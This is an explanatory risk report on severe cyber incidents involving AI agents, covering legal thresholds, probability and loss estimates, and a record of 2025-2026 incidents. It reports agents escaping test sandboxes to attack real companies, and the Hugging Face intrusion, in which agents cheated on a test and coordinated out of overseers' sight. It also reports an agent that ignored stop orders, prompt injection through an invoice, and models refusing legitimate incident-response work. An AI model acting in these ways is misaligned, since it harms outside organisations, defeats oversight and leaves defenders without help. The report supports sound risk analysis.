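# Managing the Risk of Rare but Severe Cyber Incidents Involving AI Agents

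## What is a severe cyber incident caused by an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools, with little human direction between steps. A severe cyber incident is one that causes at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Very few recorded incidents have reached that scale. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) counts two data-destroying worms (malicious software that spreads from system to system by itself) that have cost $1 billion or more since 2009: WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017 and neither involving AI.

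AI models can now find flaws in real software and write code to exploit them. Developers must decide whether to release such models, companies must decide how much access to give their agents, and insurers must decide what to charge, all before anyone has good data on the risk. People working on these decisions draw on computer security, AI safety, and the study of natural catastrophes, where a few rare events cause most of the damage.

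### What makes a system an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding". Scaffolding is software that connects the model to tools. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model returns a command, such as to open a file or run a program. The scaffolding executes the command and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to produce the next command. This loop can run many times before a person looks at it.

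NIST limited its request to systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself. It excluded ordinary chatbots, which produce text that a person then decides how to use. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, depending on the tools and permissions it is given. There is less agreement on how much human oversight an agent may have. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, include "minimal human oversight" in their definition, while NIST says only that an agent *can* run that way. A system whose every step is approved by a person is therefore an agent for NIST, but arguably not for Hayum, Egan and Withers.

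An AI agent differs from older malware in its ability to adapt. Autonomy isn't new, since worms have always spread without anyone steering them. Participants at a 2025 expert roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), pointed to the Morris worm of 1988 as a case where very simple autonomy got out of control. But an ordinary worm repeats steps that its author wrote in advance. WannaCry, for example, had no means of working around the accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. An agent could at least try something else. The distinction isn't entirely sharp, because some older worms, such as Conficker, also changed their code after release. Halstead and Righetti leave code-changing worms out of their analysis, so their estimates cover people who use AI to build a conventional worm, but not an agent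 that itself spreads.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest route to such an incident is misuse, in which a person directs an agent to attack. Suppose a ransomware gang gives an agent the names of 900 firms that supply hospitals and tells it to lock as many of their systems as it can. The agent works down the list unsupervised all weekend, and by Monday hospitals in four countries are cancelling operations.

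In a hijacking, an attacker takes control of an agent whose owner has no bad intentions. For example, a payroll company might run an agent that reads incoming invoices and can edit the records of 3,000 client firms. An attacker sends an invoice containing instructions for the agent, which follows them and redirects a month's wages. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent already has permission to make these changes.

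Overreach does not require an attacker. For example, a hosting company might ask an agent to cut its storage bill by a fifth, and the agent might delete old backups for forty thousand customers because they take up the most space. NIST calls one version of this specification gaming, where a model meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its owner never wanted. Overreach can also look like an attack. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) covers a case in which OpenAI models carried out a real hack during a cybersecurity evaluation.

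These routes call for different defenses. A developer can refuse service to the ransomware gang, but that doesn't protect the payroll company, which needed tighter limits on what its agent could change. Official documents also treat the routes separately. NIST's request for information covers hijacking and overreach and leaves misuse to separate guidance. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents thought that agents bring new kinds of security threats but that established security principles still apply if adapted.

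California's law on advanced AI, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a different boundary. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and also a model that evades its developer's or user's control. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause covers the sleeping gang's attack but may not cover one in which criminals closely supervise the agent. The law also requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, which people could dispute in any incident with several causes.

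### Where the line for "severe" falls

California's threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators later amended it to match California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with such laws, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion. The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he and his co-authors took their definition of a major AI-enabled terror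 event from the same laws.

Other thresholds are far higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous capabilities, sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about worms causing at least $10 billion in damage, roughly what NotPetya cost. Two broader surveys used even higher thresholds, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts.

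| Who uses the bar | Harm to people | Money | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Property damage or loss from a single incident |
| Halstead and Righetti | Not counted | At least $10 billion | Economic damage from one worm attack |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | One AI-driven event of any kind |
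| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Harm from one category of AI risk, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale |
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm from a capability the company tracks |

The money column doesn't quite rank the definitions by severity, because the ratio of dollars to deaths varies widely between rows and the dollars don't all measure the same thing. California's thresholds work out at $20 million per casualty, the expert panel's at $100,000 per death, and the Forecasting Research Institute's at $2 billion per death, so an accident that kills 50 people meets the institute's threshold long before most cyberattacks would. Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue, whereas California counts damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible. An outage that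 cost shops $1.5 billion in sales and damaged nothing would meet Halstead and Righetti's definition, but whether it would meet California's is open to legal argument.

Halstead and Righetti see little consensus on the right threshold. An incident that California's law treats as catastrophic can fall in the expert panel's "severe" band, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. Two people who agree on how likely each possible incident is can still give very different probabilities of a catastrophe if they use different thresholds.

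### How the choice changes the probability

Exceedance probability is the useful tool here. It is the chance that losses in a given period are at least a stated amount, and its curve never rises as that amount increases.

For worms, past incidents provide the start of such a curve. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. Only NotPetya meets a $10 billion threshold, and only just, so the rate at that level is half as high and based on a single event. There is no record of worms causing more damage than that, so estimates for larger losses rely on judgment. The typical respondent in Halstead and Righetti's survey gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, assuming AI stopped improving.

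The same drop appears in forecasts of AI harm in general. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the figure was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the amount of damage. A steady 13% chance per year is about 50% over five years, so an annual figure and a five-year figure can differ and still agree. The category matters too. Saeri and colleagues report a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from "weapons and cyberattacks", but that category combines malware with biological and autonomous weapons, and it covers only people deliberately using AI to do harm. The 21% is therefore not the chance of a $100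 billion cyberattack, much less of one that an agent starts unprompted.

That 21% is also a mean, while the other two surveys report medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. The median describes the typical expert's answer, but the mean also reflects how high the tenth expert's estimate is, which may be useful if that expert knows something the others don't.

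### Expected loss and the tail

The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the expected loss from the two big worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, is on the order of $1 billion a year. WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, so NotPetya accounts for about nine tenths of that estimate.

Losses behave this way when their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the total. In the worm survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would do between $100 million and $1 billion of damage in 2026, and a 0.095% chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The higher band adds at least $950 million to the expected loss (0.095% of $1 trillion), while the much likelier lower band adds at most $200 million (20% of $1 billion). Most of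 the expected loss therefore comes from the probability that respondents had the least basis for estimating. Their full expected losses were about ten times higher than history implies, and Halstead and Righetti found them implausible.

Expected loss also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A country that loses exactly $500 million to cybercrime every year has the same expected annual loss as one that faces a 1% chance each year of a single $50 billion incident and otherwise loses nothing. But the second country loses nothing in the median year and has a 1% chance of losing at least $1 billion in any given year, while the first country has no chance of losing that much.

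The first country can budget for its steady losses. It can pay for them out of each year's revenue, buy security until another dollar spent saves less than a dollar, and check after a year or two whether the losses have fallen. Ordinary cybercrime is somewhat like this. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, a total that can build up without any single severe incident.

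The second country can't rely on setting aside $500 million a year, because the fund would take a century to reach $50 billion and the incident could happen in year three. It needs immediate access to money, systems built so that one failure can't spread everywhere, and a recovery plan that people have practiced. It will also struggle to tell whether these measures work, because even if it does nothing, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident.

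All of this assumes a 1% chance, but nobody can estimate that chance with confidence for AI agents, partly because there are so few past events to go on. Two events in sixteen years are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from about one every 65 years to one every two years. That range also assumes a constant underlying rate, which is doubtful because defenses have improved since 2017 and AI can now do some of the work that used to require a state's resources. When people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it, they face deep uncertainty. The second country's expected annual loss is $100 million if the true chance is 0.2% a year, and $2.5 billion if it is 5%. Ten years without an incident would do little to show which is right, since the chance of that happening is 98% in the first case and 60% in the second.

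## What harm have AI agents done so far?

By early December 2026, no publicly known incident involving an AI agent had been severe in either dollars or casualties. Agents had helped people steal government records and broken into companies that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the AI developers, who choose what to publish and when.

### Attacks that people directed

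Anthropic disclosed the first large case, an espionage campaign, in November 2025. It had noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in mid-September and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the agent to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. The agent's reports were unreliable, and some listed login details that didn't work. Anthropic didn't give a figure for the damage, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

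The theft from Mexican government agencies seems to have needed far fewer resources. According to the security firm Gambit Security, an unidentified hacker used Claude for about a month from December 2025 to break into several agencies and took roughly 150 gigabytes of data, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has fewer than 195 million people, so the figure can't be a count of victims. Some of the bodies the firm named, including the national electoral institute, said they had found no breach.

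A third attack might have spread much further if defenders had not blocked it. Google said in May 2026 that a prominent criminal group had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a widely used system administration tool and planned to exploit it on a mass scale, according to Claims Journal's *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations* (2026). Google also found a North Korean military group using AI to test thousands of exploits, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). In both cases people used AI to prepare attacks rather than having an agent carry them out.

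### Agents left open to hijacking

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging accounts. It quickly became popular in January 2026, and at the end of that month a social network called Moltbook opened where such agents post messages to one another. Within days, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet, exposing about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in and about 35,000 email addresses. A criminal who found the database first could have taken over agents' accounts and posted instructions for other agents to read. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. Other researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory, some of which installed password-stealing software.

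No large loss is known to have resulted, so this is better evidence of exposure than of harm. It shows that many people will give an agent wide access to their accounts before anyone has checked the software.

Some agents caused trouble without any attacker. In February, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Meta held a security review after an engineer followed an agent's flawed advice and exposed sensitive user data to other employees, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

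### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best-documented case, the Hugging Face incident, began as a routine test. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

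In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, although they weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other. The significance of this didn't reach the people who ran incident response. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded an internal service on July 4. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, removed the agents' access and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

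The agents left their isolated environment again the next day. From July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

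The intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Their written reasoning indicates that they kept going because a public description of ExploitGym required more than the flag, but OpenAI's own version had no such requirement. A few agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, flagged it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company couldn't identify the model behind it. The commercial AI models that its staff first tried to use in the investigation refused to process real attack data. The staff switched to an openly downloadable Chinese model and did in hours what they said would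 normally take days.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On July 19 an alert at OpenAI led its staff back to the ExploitGym agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21 and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and publicly disclosed it. OpenAI made the link a week after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the June alert.

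The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other companies. The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people, each on a different service outside Hugging Face. They damaged OpenAI's own systems too, and the company had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and rebuild a research cluster.

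### The search that followed

Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the tests.

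In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model reached several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

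A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then confirmed a fourth case, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It found no other cases as serious.

Another incident, involving Meta, became public in early August. Its Muse Spark model had compromised an outside company and made unauthorized changes to the company's systems, according to Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*. Meta attributed this to a "misconfiguration by Irregular". It said it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed two more incidents involving its own models at outside testers, in which it said model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries (OpenAI, 2026).

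Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again during tests that Irregular ran (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had mistaken the systems for part of the test and had stopped in all three cases (TechCentral.ie, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Google says it learned of the incidents only in July and that they did no damage. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organization Nightingale Collective, criticized Google for disclosing the incidents late and for ruling out a deeper problem with the model too quickly (RMF24, *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, in Polish).

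### What the incidents cost

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who noticed | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic | A few successful intrusions |
| Mexican agencies | December 2025 to January 2026 | February 2026 | Gambit Security | About 150 gigabytes of data |
| Claude tests | From January 2026 | July and September 2026 | Anthropic | Four incidents, with data taken and records deleted |
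| Gemini tests | May 2026 | September 2026 | Irregular | Three intrusions, no damage according to Google |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 41 servers, credentials, private code |
| Muse Spark test | Not stated | August 2026 | Irregular | Changes to one company's systems |

None of the developers or victims has given a dollar total for any of these incidents. The harm they describe is mostly stolen data and cleanup work, which should cost far less than $1 billion in total for a handful of mid-sized intrusions.

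OpenAI's own delays may have been the largest expense. It shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described a "significant cost" but gave no amount. The expense, however large, might not count toward California's threshold, because OpenAI chose the delay as a precaution.

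The losses from the two thefts are harder to estimate. Trade secrets and government files have no market value that an outsider can look up, and fraud based on stolen tax records may not surface for years. Nobody has documented a $1 billion loss, but some of the losses are still unknown.

### Negligence or a new kind of threat?

Some security researchers think the developers were careless. Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security helps companies manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the labs took to notice, and that they should have been watching their models in real time. OpenAI's own timeline supports her criticism. Its staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and twice let the testing continue. The outside tests look careless too. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and Irregular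 wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge the negligence charge. OpenAI commissioned an independent review from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June 27 decision to let the run continue and the July 5 response.

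OpenAI and Hugging Face focus more on what the agents did after they escaped. OpenAI calls the July incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization, and argues that organizations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Hugging Face, writing before it knew whose agents they were, said the intrusion showed that autonomous attacks were "no longer theoretical". On this view, a better-run test would have prevented this incident but not future ones, because other people will soon have equally capable models and some will use them to attack on purpose.

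Anthropic has held something close to each view in turn. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased toward finding that the internet was simulated and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points while editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The revised account deserves some weight because it reflects worse on Anthropic's product than the original did.

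The two readings mostly explain different things. Negligence largely explains why the agents got out, especially in Irregular's tests, where someone had left the connection open and the models used basic techniques, but it doesn't explain how hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately came to divide up the work of an intrusion. Nobody had documented such coordination before, and better supervision of OpenAI's tests won't stop a criminal from setting it up deliberately.

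### What near misses can show

A near miss is an event that could have become severe but didn't. The expected number of severe incidents in a year is the number of all events that could become severe, including near misses, multiplied by the chance that any one of them does. The record contains a little evidence about how often such events happen and almost none about how likely they are to become severe.

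It is hard to tell how often these incidents happen. The disclosures clustered between July and September 2026 because the Hugging Face incident prompted people to look, but the break-ins go back to January, so the cluster isn't evidence of a sudden surge. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but in those runs people had told a model to attack something and had switched off its usual safeguards. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

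For the second quantity, the record consists of the nine incidents in 2026 in which a developer has confirmed that its model broke into outsiders' systems during a test: four at Anthropic, three at Google, one at Meta and the Hugging Face intrusion. None became severe. If each had carried a 28% chance of becoming severe, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record is consistent with any chance up to about 28%. The nine aren't really independent, because eight came from the same testing firm and much the same mistake. Counting those eight as one case leaves two cases and raises the upper limit to about 78%. Nobody believes the true chance is near that high, but the reasons for thinking it's low have to come from other evidence.

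Rerunning a near miss can help show how likely it was to end in harm. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, and in July the company counted that as an encouraging sign. When its researchers later restarted the run from different points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. They also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, and similar tests would help show how reliably it stops.

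Near misses also differ in which parts of a severe incident they tested. The Hugging Face agents could get in, spread and coordinate, but they showed no sign of trying to destroy anything. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini, every destructive cloud command they issued was set to simulate the action without performing it. The criminal group that Google caught in May intended to cause harm but never got to carry out its plan. No incident so far has combined the three things a billion-dollar attack would probably need: the ability to carry it out, the intent to cause harm, and a target whose failure spreads to thousands of other organizations.

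How much these incidents should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already expected. Hugging Face said the July attack matched a scenario the industry had long predicted. Someone who thought such an attack was years away should raise their estimate a good deal, while someone who already thought agents could do this has little reason to. Both also have to account for what has changed since. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems in its tests, which makes a repeat of those particular break-ins less likely, but OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

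## How much damage could one incident do?

The two big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost about $11 billion, and a worse version of either could plausibly have cost about $100 billion. These figures are the usual benchmark for how much damage an incident involving AI agents could do. They are rough because nobody audits the losses, so analysts estimate them from company accounts, infection counts and a good deal of guesswork.

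### Two worms and a faulty update

WannaCry and NotPetya both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. WannaCry appeared a month later, encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a security researcher noticed that it checked for a particular web address before doing damage. Registering the address stopped most of the encryption. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections, but the worm also got into multinational companies with offices there. It came close to wiping all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because of a local blackout.

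The $10 billion figure for NotPetya rests mainly on an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues. It is the only one Halstead and Righetti found that explains its method. The study adds up the losses that eight companies reported, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, and gets $1.8 billion. It then compares those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to the attack, and estimates that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The total is about $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

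The study's estimate could be too high because it doesn't subtract what rivals gained from the victims' lost sales, or too low because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Adding a rough allowance for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion. Another method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, scales that up to other countries, and gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust this method less, partly because the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

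There is no comparable study of WannaCry. If each infection had cost as much as one of NotPetya's, about $17,000, the total would be $4 billion. That is probably an upper limit, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from its cost to English hospitals, roughly £6 million, gives about $1 billion, but that estimate relies on several guesses.

An incident can reach this scale without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding complexity in cyberspace* describes it as the largest IT outage in history, with about $5 billion in losses across airlines, banks, hospitals and shops. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, found estimates from $1 billion to $5.4 billion and chose $1.7 billion, because the highest estimate conflicted with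 insurers' figures.

The CrowdStrike outage is the nearest precedent for overreach by an AI agent. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to computers at thousands of companies, all of which trusted its updates, so one faulty update reached them at about the same time. An agent with similar access could make a similar mistake. The update only crashed the machines. Deleting their data would probably have cost much more.

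### How often worms have cost $1 billion

Two $1 billion worms occurred between 2009 and 2025, a base rate of about 13% a year. Together they cost $11 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year over those sixteen years, which Halstead and Righetti round to $1 billion. The lowest estimates for both worms would give about $0.2 billion a year and the highest about $1.3 billion.

Ordinary cybercrime costs far more each year than a single $100 billion worm would. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion a year worldwide and that businesses bear about another $200 billion in losses and response costs. The worm would add about a quarter to one year's total, but it would do so within days, and many of its victims would need the same repair specialists at the same time.

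The 13% covers only worms, and other kinds of incident have also reached $1 billion. Johansmeyer lists four others since 2009, all in 2023 or 2024: the CrowdStrike outage and attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit, the health payments company Change Healthcare, and CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. Adding the two worms makes six in sixteen years, three times the rate for worms alone. This rate is more relevant to severe incidents in general, but small errors in the loss estimates could change it. Johansmeyer puts MOVEit and CDK at exactly $1 billion, and without them the rate would fall by a third.

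### The dispute over older worms

Starting the count in 2009 leaves out the years when worms were most common. Johansmeyer's list begins in 1998 and includes four email worms from 2000 to 2004 that caused losses, in the prices of the time, of $15 billion (ILOVEYOU), $18.9 billion (Klez), $37 billion (SoBig) and $38 billion (MyDoom). In 2025 dollars, nine worms between 1998 and 2008 cost more than $15 billion each, and no worm has done so since.

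If these figures are right, there has been a $15 billion worm about every three years on average since 1998, but none since 2009. The average annual loss also depends on the starting year. Everything on Johansmeyer's list comes to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, or nearly $13 billion a year, while Halstead and Righetti's figure for worms since 2009 is $1 billion a year.

The old figures are poorly founded. Many of the largest come from mi2g, a security firm that never published its method and was accused by critics of inflating its numbers to attract attention. Halstead and Righetti compared mi2g's figures with a long-running survey of US organizations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. Between 1999 and 2003, mi2g's estimates of damage from major attacks grew 46-fold, while the losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. If damage had grown at the survey's rate, the 2003 total would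 have been about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. Estimates for single worms vary almost as widely. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, the figures for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

Johansmeyer admits that the sourcing is weak, and describes the choice of one figure, for the 1998 virus Chernobyl, as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". But he trusts mi2g, and even takes other experts' criticism of the firm as a sign of its credibility, which is a weak argument. He argues that even if the high figures are exaggerated, 27 years of major cyber incidents cost only slightly more than the natural disasters of 2024, which did $320 billion of damage.

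Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the damage figures from before 2005 were ten or more times too high. If the figures for the nine costliest old worms are all ten times too high, none of those worms reached $15 billion, but each still cost more than $1 billion in 2025 dollars. The evidence that $1 billion worms used to be common is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for frequent $15 billion worms, which is very weak.

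There are other reasons to set the older record aside. SoBig and MyDoom did most of their harm by flooding networks with traffic, which is easier to recover from than destroyed data. Security was also much weaker then. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers, whereas states were behind both of the big worms of 2017. The older period is a poor guide to today's risk if lone hackers still can't write such worms, but it becomes the closest precedent if AI gives them that ability back.

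### A WannaCry that nobody stopped

Halstead and Righetti also estimate how much damage WannaCry could have done if it had no kill switch and nobody had installed the software patch that Microsoft had released about two months earlier. Their simplest model starts from the actual 230,000 infections and $2 billion of damage, a figure within their range for WannaCry. Before the kill switch took effect, infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, there would have been 230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2) infections after *t* more hours. The model also assumes that every infection costs the same, about $8,700.

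| Extra hours of spread | Infections if doubling continues | Damage if doubling continues | Infections on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion | 2 million |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion | 23 million |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion | About 150 million |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | About 210 million |

By the thirteenth hour, the modeled attack has reached all of the roughly 400 million computers that ran a vulnerable version of Windows. Halstead and Righetti think the resulting damage estimate, in the trillions, is far too high.

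One reason is that the doubling can't last. As a worm spreads, more of the machines it tries to infect already have it, so growth slows and the total follows an S-shaped curve. The last column of the table uses the standard form of that curve, with the same starting point and initial speed, and 400 million vulnerable machines. The correction is negligible at eight hours and cuts the total by about half at thirteen. But the curve still reaches 95% of the vulnerable machines after about eighteen hours, so the slowdown alone only delays the damage.

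The delay gives defenders time to disconnect machines and install the patch. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. A worm that stayed quiet at first would leave defenders less time, but it would be harder to write.

Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Cleanup also gets cheaper per machine, because a method that works on the first million machines can work on the next 99 million. Halstead and Righetti therefore think damage above $100 billion is less plausible, though they call this a subjective guess.

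They made two other rough estimates based on what NotPetya did to Ukraine. If a global version had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, the total would have been $408 billion, but that relies on the finance minister's doubtful figure. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's computers, as one official said it did in Ukraine, they estimated that replacing them would have cost $25 billion. However, their inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, multiply to $50 billion. Neither estimate includes lost business.

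### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published three worm scenarios in 2019. For each one, it estimated how many companies in each industry the worm would reach, how many computers it would infect at each company, and how long business would be interrupted. According to Halstead and Righetti, the worm in the mildest scenario infects 250,000 companies and about 30 million computers, costing $85 billion. Lost productivity and consumption make up $50 billion of this, and knock-on losses at other businesses another $26 billion. The second scenario assumes that the worm works on 97% of the world's devices instead of 43%, which raises the cost to $159 billion. In the third, the worm also deletes backups, and the cost is $193 billion.

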